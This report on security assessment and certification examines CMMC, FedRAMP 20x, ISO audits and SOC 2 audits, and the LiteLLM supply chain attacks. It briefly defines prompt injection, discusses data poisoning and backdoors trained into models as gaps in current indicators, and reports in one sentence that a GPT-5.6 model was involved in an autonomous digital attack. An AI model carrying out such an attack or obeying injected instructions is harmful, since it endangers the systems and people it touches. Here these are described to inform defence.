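A Florida assessment firm has sued the Pentagon, arguing that the Pentagon bypassed public rulemaking. The firm sued a day before Davies's confirmation hearing as national cyber director, according to *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026). A win might not restore Phase II for everyone. McLaughlin and Rishikof had noted in September that, after a 2025 Supreme Court decision, a court might limit relief to the companies that sue. The Pentagon could also remove much of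 the procedural objection by putting its reforms through public comment.

### Where the reform stands

The Pentagon gave a CMMC Reform Task Force 60 days, until mid-September, to review the programme. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that the task force's members come from several Pentagon offices, the Small Business Administration and the White House, and that Davies promised to publish its report. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) told small businesses that the request for comments asked about using existing commercial security products and making better use of self-assessment. Both questions suggest a move towards a lighter scheme.

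Contractors recommend that the Pentagon mark controlled unclassified information (CUI) consistently, which would cost the contractors nothing. A company that can't tell which documents count as CUI can't tell which of its systems need protection, or even which level it needs.

On 9 September, two days before the 60 days ran out, Davies said staff were still reading more than 10,000 pages of responses. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The outside assessments were still on hold in December, a month after Phase II was due to begin.

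### An AI framework built on CMMC

In December 2025, seven months before the suspension, Congress had given CMMC another job. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI and machine-learning technology it acquires. The section covers the components as well as the finished systems, including source code, model weights, training data and the methods that developers used. The framework has to address:

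- risks from insiders, and the training of staff
- supply chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data
- tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of systems and data
- continuous monitoring and the reporting of incidents

The Pentagon must build this as an extension of existing frameworks, including CMMC, and write it into its procurement rules. Section 1512 covers the department's own use of AI. It requires a policy for securing AI systems throughout their life against threats such as altered models and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

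CMMC suits only some of the risks that Section 1513 covers. Its rules on access and monitoring would help protect model weights from theft, much as they protect technical drawings. Poisoned data and counterfeit chips would need new requirements, because a contractor can keep a dataset confidential after somebody else has poisoned it. The way CMMC levels are chosen would also need to change, because a model trained entirely on public data might involve no CUI but could still be dangerous in a weapon if someone sabotaged it.

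Section 1513 required a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026, four weeks before the suspension. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework. The suspension doesn't cancel the Pentagon's duties under Section 1513, since a memo cannot change a statute and the CMMC regulations have not been repealed. But if the Pentagon added AI requirements to CMMC today, its contracts could require only self-assessments from AI companies. Self-assessment would be a weak check for poisoned data, because even an honest developer may not know that the data is poisoned.

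Bringing back outside assessments would not be enough either, because assessors who can check a company's passwords and networks would also have to learn to examine a training pipeline. Signed build records like those SLSA uses would reduce that work and come closer to the continuous checking Davies wants.

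## How do indicators enter a government authorisation package?

A CMMC result helps determine whether a company may win a defence contract. Before a US federal agency puts a system into use, a senior official must also sign an authorisation to operate (ATO). By signing, the official accepts the risk of running that system for a particular purpose. The official bases the decision on a set of documents called the authorisation package. Campbell wants SCAMM results to be included in this package, among other places.

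### From a proposed system to a signature

Agencies follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, which has seven steps, as Teuscher (2025), in *Automating the RMF*, explains. Suppose a federal agency that insures crops wants to sort claims with the model that the small company fine-tuned on insurance data:

1. Prepare: The agency names the people responsible, including the authorising official.
2. Categorise: It decides how much harm would follow if somebody leaked, altered or blocked the information in the system.
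3. Select: It chooses safeguards to match from NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53.
4. Implement: The company and the agency put the controls in place and describe each one in a system security plan.
5. Assess: An assessor tests the controls and writes up the findings in a security assessment report.
6. Authorise: The official reads the plan, the report and a plan of action and milestones, which lists every open weakness with an owner and a date for fixing it. The official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
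7. Monitor: The agency keeps checking the controls, and the official can withdraw the authorisation if the risk grows.

The official can also authorise a short trial before all the controls are in place, according to the NIST guidance quoted in FedRAMP's *RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks*.

A maturity assessment could supply material for several of these documents:

| Document | What it contains | What a maturity assessment could add |
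|---|---|---|
| System security plan | The system's scope and how each control works | A target, such as a signed attestation for every model build |
| Security assessment report | What the assessor tested and found | The measured value and the evidence for it |
| Plan of action and milestones | Open weaknesses, owners and dates | The gaps behind a low value |
| Monitoring reports | What has changed since the decision | The trend in the value |

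All four entries come from the indicators. The overall level has no obvious place in the table, though an official might use it as background, for instance to decide how closely the assessor should examine a supplier.

### What happens to a finding of 88%

Suppose the company's security plan requires a signed attestation for every model build, but only 44 of the 50 builds in the past six months (88%) have one.

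The assessor starts by checking the figure. The 50 builds include every build in the company's deployment log, and the 44 signatures are valid. Of the other six builds, engineers deleted four after experiments. The remaining two went into service, and one is the version the agency wants to use, which an engineer built on a laptop during an outage. The assessor then tries to deploy a test model without an attestation, and the system accepts it. The assessor therefore reports that the company does not fully meet the requirement, names the two builds and explains that nothing prevents another build from being deployed without an attestation.

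The assessor then rates the residual risk, which is the risk left after the other safeguards, as moderate. The company recorded a hash of the agency's model on release day, so it would notice if somebody replaced the file later, but it cannot show that nobody tampered with the weights before that. Few people had access to the laptop, but a tampered model could affect which farmers get paid.

The plan of action turns this into work with dates:

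| Action | Owner | Due | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the agency's model on the company's build platform | Head of engineering | 15 January 2027 | A valid attestation that matches the deployed file |
| Block every model that has no valid attestation | Security team | 31 March 2027 | A log of the system rejecting the assessor's test model |

The official could wait for the rebuild before signing, or sign now on the condition that staff review every claim until it is finished.

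A maturity level would leave out almost all of this detail. With full marks for the other two attestation sub-indicators, the company would score 0.40 × 0.88 + 0.60 = 0.952 for attestation in SCAMM, just above the threshold for Level 5. An official who saw only the level would not learn that the agency's own model came from a laptop. The score would be the same if all six unattested builds had been deleted experiments, even though the agency would then have almost nothing to worry about.

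A maturity level describes a supplier, but the authorising official has to accept the risk of one system in one use. The level also doesn't include a specific weakness, the person responsible for fixing it or a due date, so nobody could use it to check in April whether the company had kept its promise.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), a paper on evidence for AI agents' work, points out that a signed build attestation can establish provenance without proving that a requirement has been met. Even full attestation coverage would therefore not be enough to show compliance.

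### FedRAMP's older route

Since 2011, FedRAMP has organised assessments of cloud services that agencies can reuse, so that each agency does not have to repeat the work. In its older route, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue, the cloud provider writes a security plan, an independent firm audits it and an agency authorises the service. The plan often runs from 800 to more than 1,000 pages, according to Teuscher, and the assessments are annual, so the plan may no longer match the system by the time an official reads it.

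A long document also does not guarantee a careful decision. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) investigates the approval of a large Microsoft cloud product. In 2024, government reviewers complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" and could not vouch for the product's security, but FedRAMP authorised it.

In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a second route called 20x. It replaces most of the written description with evidence that a provider's systems produce continuously.

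### What a Key Security Indicator is

A Key Security Indicator is a short statement of something that should be true of a secure cloud service. It resembles one of AISMM's control objectives and is not itself a number. The provider decides how to show that the statement is true and supplies the measures.

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes, for example, an indicator called Validating Resource Integrity, which reads in full, "Use cryptographic methods to validate the integrity of machine-based information resources." Such resources include servers, software and their settings. FedRAMP links the indicator to 14 controls in NIST's catalogue but does not prescribe which method to use.

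The provider explains its choice in a document that FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) defines. For this indicator, a provider might write:

| What the record has to cover | Example entry |
|---|---|
| The measures and their purpose | The share of running files whose hash matches the approved release; the share of deployments in which the system checked a signature first |
| How often they run | Every hour for hashes; at every deployment for signatures |
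| Verification of the measures | A second engineer confirms that they cover every server |
| Verification of the automation | A reviewer reads the scripts and compares their output with a manual count |
| Validation | A tester alters a file; the hash check reports it within the hour, and the deployment system rejects it |
| History | Daily results for up to a year, and a summary of the past 30 days |

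Verifying a measure means checking that it suits the indicator, and validating it means checking that it is in place and works. A provider that measured only how many files have a hash on record could pass validation but should fail verification, because a recorded hash does not reveal a change until somebody compares it with the file.

During the second pilot, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025) also required clear pass/fail criteria. The current list of required entries omits them, but providers would be wise to keep them, because without them a reader cannot tell whether a result such as 99.2% of files matching is normal or a sign of a break-in.

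### Outcomes without levels

FedRAMP describes the indicators as outcomes. They do not form a maturity scale, because they have no set order and are not added up to reach a level. The term "outcome" is slightly loose, since more than half of the current indicators require the provider to "persistently" review something, such as its training, backups or logs, and reviewing is a practice. The upper levels of ISO/IEC 33020 include similar practices.

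FedRAMP has four classes, from A to D, which it says show the depth of assessment. Agencies need a higher class for more sensitive work, so although the classes look like maturity levels, a Class B service could be better run than a Class C one.

Maturity still affects how hard the process is. According to Aprio's *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026), two providers seeking the same class can face very different amounts of work, depending on how far they have automated their security. A provider whose engineers check settings by hand may be as secure as one with automated checks, but it would have to build the automation first.

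### The package and the people who check it

Under the FedRAMP (2026) rules, the 20x package consists of an overview of the service, the Security Decision Record, and an example of the reports the provider will issue after certification. The record replaces the system security plan. A provider that has no measures for an indicator must explain why and describe the resulting risk to customers.

That explanation partly serves the purpose of the plan of action. Separate rules cover how quickly providers should deal with vulnerabilities, but the required entries for an indicator do not include a date for closing the gap, so the crop insurance agency would still need its own list of dated actions.

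Providers submit much of the package in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and FedRAMP publishes templates called schemas. A program can check in seconds whether a file matches its schema, and an agency's software can extract one indicator for hundreds of services. But a false entry will still pass this check if it is in the right format.

The automated checks on the service itself matter more. Class C providers must have at least two automated methods for each indicator, and Class D providers at least four. If all 46 current indicators apply, Class C providers need at least 92 methods and Class D providers at least 184. The number of methods is a poor guide to their quality, since two methods that read the same faulty log will produce the same error. Some indicators are also hard to automate. One requires the provider to review and demonstrate its executives' support for security.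 A program could check whether executives approved a budget or attended a meeting, but not whether they would delay a profitable release to fix a flaw.

Four parties have separate jobs:

- The provider builds the checks, writes the package and applies. It remains responsible for the package's accuracy even if a consultant supplied the information, and it must have checked the package within the past seven days.
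- An independent assessor verifies and validates the provider's entries. For Classes B to D, the assessment must be no more than three months old, though an assessor can update one that is up to nine months old by reviewing the changes.
- FedRAMP reviews the result and certifies the service.
- The agency decides whether to authorise the service for its own purpose.

According to its changelog, FedRAMP began calling its own approval a "certification" instead of an "authorisation" in May 2026. The new name makes it clearer that the agency's official still has to accept the risk.

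Schellman, an assessment firm, reports that its assessors now go through scripts and code live with the provider instead of requesting packs of evidence in advance. This gives the provider less control over what the assessor sees. Schellman also reports that most providers are only partly automated, so assessors still have to write long explanations of which results come from automation and whether they are accurate.

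### What the two pilots found

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and covered services for low-risk information. It produced 26 complete submissions and 13 authorisations, the first in under eight weeks, according to the software company Platform28. FedRAMP (2025) announced in July that the first four authorisations went to Flock Safety, Infusion Points, Meridian Knowledge Solutions and Vanta.

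Teuscher led several submissions to this pilot and published an account of the work. At the time, the pilot had 51 requirements, which FedRAMP called validations, in seven groups. FedRAMP wanted providers to automate the checks for at least 80% of them. Teuscher's team needed only one or two full-time engineers. It collected most of the evidence from tools it already used to build and run its software, and reused material from earlier audits.

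One of Teuscher's examples shows how a design decision can replace compliance work. The team's vulnerability scanner normally ran on a server with its own operating system, which somebody would have had to patch and document. The team moved the scanner into a container (an isolated package that holds a program and what it needs to run), so it didn't have to manage that operating system.

Teuscher also advises providers not to aim for perfect scores, because an agency can make a good decision about a partly met indicator if the report is accurate. The 88% finding fits this advice well.

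The study is a participant's report and includes no measurements from a comparable Rev5 assessment. The team also benefited from audits that other companies may not have done, so a newcomer would probably need more than the one or two engineers reported.

The second pilot, from November 2025 to March 2026, extended the approach to moderate-risk information. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions, authorised the first group on 6 March and had authorised six more providers by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026). Reviews went faster when submissions used a consistent format, defined what counted as a failure and put the assessor's comments beside the provider's results. It also helped if the assessor had read the code behind the automated checks.

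The assessors liked working closely with providers but did not know how deeply to test or how much of the service to cover. FedRAMP concluded that assessors need more guidance. Until they have it, two assessors could examine the same service to very different depths, and an agency would see the same certification either way.

FedRAMP evaluated its own pilots and considers them a success. The pilots show that providers can produce this kind of evidence and that reviewers can use it. To learn whether the new route finds more weaknesses than the old one, somebody would have to assess the same services by both routes and compare the findings.

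### The rules now in force

FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules on 24 June 2026, opening 20x to providers outside the pilots. The rules are valid until the end of 2028. The current set has 46 indicators in ten themes, five of which FedRAMP marks as optional in some cases.

Some sources still give older counts. AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* explains 63 indicators from the pilot period, and Knox Systems (2026) gives 56 for low-risk services and 61 for moderate ones on a page that also describes the June rules. FedRAMP merged some indicators and moved others into separate rules, so the drop to 46 does not mean that it removed a quarter of the safeguards. For example, one training indicator now covers what four did in the second pilot.

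| Class | Closest older level | Automated methods for each indicator | Assessment by a firm FedRAMP recognises | 20x certifications in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None; for low-risk trials | Optional | Optional | 7 |
| B | Low | At least one recommended | Required | 12 from the pilots |
| C | Moderate | At least two | Required | 1 under the full rules, 14 from the pilots |
| D | High | At least four | Required | None |

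The certification counts come from Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

FedRAMP is closing Rev5 gradually. The Consolidated Rules become mandatory for existing Rev5 services on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will not accept new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

### Can a provider reuse an earlier assessment?

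Many cloud companies already pay for other assessments, so in January 2026 FedRAMP proposed accepting some of them for a temporary, low-risk authorisation. These included CMMC Level 2, ISO/IEC 27001 (an information security standard) and SOC 2 Type II (an auditor's report on how a service company's controls worked over a period).

FedRAMP argued that when a purchase is small, neither the provider nor the agency has much reason to begin the authorisation process, so officials go without the tool. If 500 officials use a service that costs $10 per user per month, the provider earns $60,000 a year, and its profit would pay only a fraction of one security engineer's salary. An agency might spend tens of thousands of dollars reviewing the same service.

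Under the proposal, a provider would have linked its existing audit to 13 indicators and stated which answers no auditor had checked. The result would have lasted up to a year.

The final version is narrower in some ways and looser in others. In *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026), FedRAMP decided to start with SOC 2 Type II, though it acknowledged complaints about the quality of those audits. It gave providers two years to schedule an assessment for a higher class. The June rules accept a SOC 2 Type II report, an assessment by GovRAMP (a similar programme for state governments) or an earlier FedRAMP assessment. The provider must have completed the assessment within the past 12 months, and it counts only towards Class A.

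CMMC Level 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 are not on the June list. The Pentagon suspended its outside CMMC assessments three weeks after the rules came out, so the suspension cannot explain why CMMC was left off.

FedRAMP stresses that this is not reciprocity, meaning it does not treat the other assessment as equal to its own. The provider must still address seven indicators and explain its answers, since "just saying 'see SOC 2 report' is not particularly helpful". None of the seven comes from the supply chain theme, so an agency that tries out an AI service in Class A may have no evidence about the service's suppliers beyond what the earlier auditor examined.

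### The AI services that have come through 20x

FedRAMP gave AI services priority in the second pilot, and several are now available to agencies. The AI search company Perplexity received the first Class C certification under the full rules, which FedRAMP announced on 2 November. The General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture can now use Perplexity's products, according to Will. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government has one in Class B. Providers, including Anthropic, have begun the process for nearly 100 products.

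These certifications apply to cloud services, and the models inside can change. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that in August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to government users through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorised. A few weeks earlier, one of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. According to FedRAMP, providers once had to request approval for significant changes, but under the Consolidated Rules they notify customers instead. An official who authorised a service in spring may therefore be responsible for a different model by autumn. The official could make the ATO conditional on the agency testing each new model before staff use it.

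The 46 indicators do not mention training data, model weights or where a model came from. Three come close:

- The provider has to identify and reduce supply chain risks. A careful provider might include poisoned training data, but another could consider only its software libraries and hosting company.
- It has to monitor outside software automatically for newly discovered vulnerabilities. A backdoor that an attacker trained into a base model would not normally appear on a list of software flaws.
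- It has to check the integrity of its systems cryptographically, which could reveal a later change to the weights but not earlier poisoning.

NIST's catalogue includes a control, SR-4 (Provenance), under which an organisation documents the origin of its systems and their data. FedRAMP does not list this control as related to any of the 46 indicators.

Since November, FedRAMP's public marketplace has shown which outside resources each service uses and whether FedRAMP has certified them. If a service depends on another company's model, an official may be able to identify that company from the listing, but the listing would not show what data the company used for training.

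### NIST's unfinished controls for AI

NIST has been working on a more direct solution since 2025. An overlay adapts its control catalogue to a particular kind of system by adding, removing or explaining controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* plans overlays for five cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. They would cover components such as training data, test data, weights and settings. (NIST changed the project's name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents call the overlays COSAiS.)

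Progress has been slow. NIST originally aimed to publish a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI for discussion at a workshop. As of its October update, the project page listed only that outline and the concept paper from August 2025. The overlay for developers, which would be the most useful for questions about training data and weights, does not yet have an outline.

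Until NIST finishes, an agency that wants evidence about a model's origins has to write the requirement itself. The crop insurance agency could ask the company to report each month the share of its model builds that have valid attestations and a list of any unattested builds in service. FedRAMP designed its schemas as a minimum that providers may extend, so a company that already uses 20x could publish both alongside its other metrics.

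## What do boards and auditors do with the results?

A company's own leaders use the same indicators to decide how much to spend on security, where to spend it and which gaps to tolerate. The board of directors sets the limits on risk and approves the budget. Many boards have a risk committee that examines the figures in more detail. An AI council, usually made up of managers from security, engineering and legal, approves particular uses of AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's AISMM includes such a council in its governance category.

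### A target for each area

Few companies need the top level everywhere, so a board has to choose a target level for each area. For many large companies, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests Level 3 or 4 in governance, identity, monitoring and the technical categories, and Level 5 only in the few categories that matter most to the company's use of AI. A small company, or one that has just started using AI, might begin with Level 2 or 3. These ranges are expert judgement, and the alliance gives no breach figures to support them.

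A target also needs a date. The alliance gives "Reach Level 4 in Security Monitoring within 12 months" as a good goal and "improve AI monitoring" as a poor one. It recommends reassessing every year, and checking the most urgent gaps quarterly if the company is large or its risks are high. A first self-assessment across all twelve categories takes about 30 minutes. The result is enough to decide where to look more closely, but a board shouldn't treat it as established.

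### A sample report

Suppose the company that fine-tunes models on insurance claims gives its board a report in December 2026. The table covers six of AISMM's categories. The blocking indicator is the unmet requirement that the company has to satisfy first.

| Category | Current level | Target | Blocking indicator | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 4 | 3 | None | Chief executive | Reached |
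| Identity and access | 4 | 3 | None | Head of IT | Reached |
| Security monitoring | 3 | 3 | None | Head of security | Reached |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 2 | None | Head of engineering | Reached |
| Model security | 3 | 4 | The deployment system accepts unsigned models | Head of engineering | 30 September 2027 |
| Development and supply chain | 1 | 3 | 14 of 40 build tools update automatically, without any check | Head of engineering | 31 March 2027 |

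The current levels and the targets both average 3.0, so a board that saw only the averages would think the company had met its targets. A weakest-link rule would put the company at Level 1, which would alarm the board without showing that four of the six areas need no further work.

With the full table, the board can move money from governance and identity, which are above target, to the supply chain. Supply chain work should come before model security, because a malicious build tool could tamper with a model before the company signs it. The alliance notes similar dependencies in AISMM, where Level 4 in some categories depends on Level 3 in others.

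The risk committee may also have to grant exceptions. If the company can't pin one of the 14 tools until its supplier fixes a fault, the committee could allow the unpinned tool until the end of January, provided it runs on a machine with no access to the signing keys. Without an end date, the exception would in effect lower the target permanently. A board can also close a gap on paper by lowering the target, so the report should show any target that has changed since the previous report.

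The AI council can't approve a new product on the profile alone, because AISMM assesses the security programme, not individual projects. But the council can use the profile to see where to be careful. For example, it might allow a model that drafts letters for staff to check, but wait until the company has pinned its build tools before allowing one that pays claims automatically.

### What each kind of audit covers

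An internal auditor can check the sample report by picking ten of the 40 build tools at random and reading their settings. Outside auditors can use the same settings, logs and policies, but they answer different questions:

| Instrument | Who gives the result | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | An independent accountant | Whether the company's controls are suitably designed on one date | Whether staff go on using them |
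| SOC 2 Type II | An independent accountant | Whether the controls also worked over a period, often six to twelve months | Later changes, and systems outside the report's scope |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body | Whether the company's management of information security conforms to the standard | Whether a particular product is secure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Whether the company's management of AI conforms to the standard | Whether a particular AI system is safe or secure |
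| AI-CAIQ | The provider itself | Which safeguards from the Cloud Security Alliance's AI catalogue the provider says it has | Whether the answers are true |

Suppose a company requires two engineers to approve every release. In a SOC 2 Type I audit, the auditor checks that the rule exists and makes sense. In a Type II audit, the auditor also checks a sample of releases from the audit period for both approvals. Either audit results in a report with the auditor's opinion rather than a certificate, so the phrase "SOC 2 certified", common on company websites, is not quite accurate. Customers should check the report for its scope and any failed tests.

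The scope of an audit report matters a great deal for AI services because one service often passes data to another. LLM Gateway, which routes customers' requests to various AI models, says its SOC 2 Type II report covers only its own service. The companies that run the models have their own certifications and data policies.

ISO/IEC 27001 has gaps here too. In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) compared the texts of five frameworks with a list of ways AI can undermine security in government bodies. They found that the standard's supplier controls fit acquired software better than models called through an API. No control covers staff outside IT who start using AI tools on their own, and such tools don't appear on a normal list of assets. The comparison is their own reading of the texts, which they still plan to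 test with experts.

The AI-CAIQ is quick to compare across providers, but a customer should ask for the figures behind the answers and who checked them.

### CEDAR-42001: is a conforming practice good enough?

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor decides whether a practice conforms. A board also needs to know whether the practice is strong enough, given the harm a failure could cause. CEDAR-42001, which Surve and colleagues designed for AI systems that control physical machines, adds this judgement of strength to each line of the audit.

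The assessor answers 159 questions, each about one requirement of the standard, and a set of rules turns each answer into an ordinary audit finding. The assessor then scores the practice from 0 (no evidence) to 4 on five criteria:

| Criterion | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Records connect responsibilities, decisions and changes to the requirement |
| Operationalisation | Staff carry out the practice consistently |
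| Monitoring | Indicators or reviews show whether it works |
| Improvement | Staff correct weaknesses and learn from them |
| Cross-layer integration | Managers, engineers and the people who supervise the machines coordinate their work |

Further rules convert the five scores into a level: Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Managed or Optimized. Managed also requires sufficient scores for monitoring and improvement, so good records alone are not enough. The target level depends on how much physical harm is possible and whether the practice is critical to safety or security. A practice that conforms but is below its target gets a recommendation to strengthen it.

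Surve and colleagues apply this to an accident in October 2023, in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, but then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. One of the resulting findings concerns how Cruise communicated about the accident, and another concerns how the vehicle is controlled after a collision. Both are major nonconformities at the Initial level, with a target of Managed. In an ordinary audit they would look equally serious, and the audit would show little about how their remedies differ.

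The scores separate the communication problem from the vehicle control problem. Communication scored 2 for traceability, 1 for operationalisation and 0 for the rest, and the lack of monitoring held it back first. Vehicle control scored 2, 1, 1, 0 and 1 on the same criteria, and the lack of improvement held it back. A board could give the first problem to the managers responsible for disclosure and the second to the engineers who test whether the vehicle stays still.

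This example shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence that the method would have helped beforehand. Surve and colleagues could answer only 51 of the 159 questions from public records, and they used the same records to score the practices and to interpret the results.

The other trial, on the fictional fleet operator, shows why conforming practices can still fall short. The operator averaged 2.78 for traceability but only 1.86 for monitoring and 1.65 for integration. One of its weaknesses was in the supply chain, where it had not fully checked a perception model bought from a supplier.

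The trial also shows a weakness in how the method summarises scores. A practice counts as high-assurance if it averages at least 2.5 across monitoring, improvement and integration, so scores of 4, 4 and 0 would be enough. When Surve and colleagues also required a minimum of 2 on each criterion, the number of high-assurance practices fell from 49 to 43. They have not yet tested whether different assessors would give the same scores, or whether the recommended actions prevent accidents.

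### The attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a program that gives developers one interface to more than 100 models. Users downloaded it almost 3.5 million times in a single day at the end of March 2026, according to TechInformed.

A week earlier, attackers had used LiteLLM's security scanner, Trivy, to break into its release process. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three causes. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy's version, so its build system ran a copy that attackers had tampered with. All the build steps shared one environment. LiteLLM also kept long-lived passwords for publishing releases in that environment, where the scanner could read them.

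On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI. The malware collected passwords and cloud keys from the machines of people who installed it. A bug in the malware caused a crash, which led researchers to discover it.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) says PyPI blocked them at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload at 10:39. The longer period is the safer assumption, since LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns anyone who installed the package before 16:00. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it pinned its dependencies.

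### The credentials and the allegations against Delve

TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that LiteLLM's website still displayed SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials the day after the attack. LiteLLM had obtained them through Delve, a compliance start-up.

Sources differ on which type of SOC 2 report LiteLLM had. In early 2025 LiteLLM listed a Type I report and expected a Type II report by 15 April. TechInformed found that by March 2026 one LiteLLM page claimed a Type II report and another offered reports of both types. LiteLLM was therefore claiming the stronger Type II report at the time of the attack, but that claim doesn't show how well the auditor did the work.

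In *Delve*, an anonymous writer called deepdelver had already accused the company of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never took place. The writer also alleged that Delve produced the audit reports itself and that the supposedly independent auditors merely signed them. Of 494 leaked reports, 493 were nearly identical and contained the same typo, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Audit reports often reuse standard wording, so the similarity doesn't prove fraud, but it is a good reason to ask what the auditors tested at each company.

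Delve denies the allegations. On 20 March it said that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors write the final opinions, and that customers may use their own auditor. On 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack, it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests.

TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator later parted ways with Delve, and WeMoral mentions a class action. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations, and no one appears to have shown publicly whether LiteLLM's own audits were defective.

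Companies that rely on a flawed certification may bear the legal liability, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). A board that accepts suppliers' SOC 2 reports should therefore make sure that somebody reads them and checks who the auditor was.

### Would a sound audit have prevented the attack?

A careful auditor could have found some of the causes, most likely the publishing passwords, because auditors routinely ask who and what can access sensitive credentials. SOC 2 also has a criterion for managing suppliers, which could have led an auditor to the scanner.

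The unpinned version would have been easier to miss. Auditors generally like to see a vulnerability scanner, so Trivy probably counted in LiteLLM's favour, and neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 specifically requires a company to pin its build tools. Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* makes the broader point that standard audits don't in themselves stop malicious dependencies. The blocking indicator in the sample report, which counts build tools that update without a check, would have found this problem, but LiteLLM would still have had to fix it before the attackers arrived.

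After the attack, LiteLLM replaced its passwords, hired Google's Mandiant to investigate, separated its build steps and began signing its Docker images. On 30 March it promised to renew both credentials with Vanta, another compliance company, and to find independent auditors (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*). The new SOC 2 Type II report followed on 8 September, and *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says an independent auditor validated it. In its current answer about certifications, LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* lists only SOC 2, not ISO 27001.

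Six weeks later, on 21 October, attackers got another malicious release onto PyPI and Docker (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). This time, as at SolarWinds, the company's own system built and signed the release. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its security work after March did not prevent the second attack.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody accidentally published the master key to an internal platform. Staff soon noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. In October the attackers used the key to reach the platform, and from there took control of LiteLLM's code repositories.

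Nothing suggests that the new audit was unsound. If its scope included the experimental platform, an auditor could have caught the key by sampling that incident and asking for proof of revocation. But no audit completed in September could have caught another weakness, which appeared only in the week of the attack. LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a device in its office, to approve each release. To publish fixes faster, it had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release. An automatic alert could have notified managers of the change, although Jensen and Wang note that the attackers had enough access to remove the rule themselves.

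The SOC 2 report would have been more useful to LiteLLM's board if it had included the number of exposed keys that nobody had revoked and the age of the oldest. The master key had been exposed for 104 days when the report came out.

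## Do higher levels mean fewer breaches?

LiteLLM suffered its second attack six weeks after its new audit report came out. That case alone shows little about the value of audits, because nobody knows how many other attacks the company's improvements stopped. Researchers have to compare many organisations to find out whether those at higher maturity levels suffer fewer breaches.

A customer choosing a supplier only needs to know whether higher levels predict fewer breaches, but a company deciding whether to pay for the next level needs to know whether moving up would prevent some. Higher levels could predict fewer breaches without preventing any. For example, if well-run companies tend to hold incident drills and also to patch quickly, holding drills would predict fewer breaches even if only the patching prevented them.

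### What a fair test would compare

A maturity level can predict breaches only if different assessors would give the organisation about the same level, the practices it requires hinder real attackers, and staff keep following those practices after the assessment.

To test whether higher levels mean fewer breaches, researchers would choose organisations of similar size, in similar industries, with similarly valuable data. Assessors would record each organisation's level at the start, because many companies improve their security only after a breach. Someone who did not know the levels would then count incidents over the next year or two, using the same definition of an incident for every organisation.

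A study comparing breach rates between maturity levels would have to be large. Suppose 10% of companies at Level 2 suffer a serious breach each year, compared with 5% at Level 3. Researchers would need to follow about 430 companies at each level for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. There are far too few frontier AI developers for such a study.

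The nearest evidence comes from studies of automated scores, individual security practices and insurance claims.

### Scorecard results and known vulnerabilities

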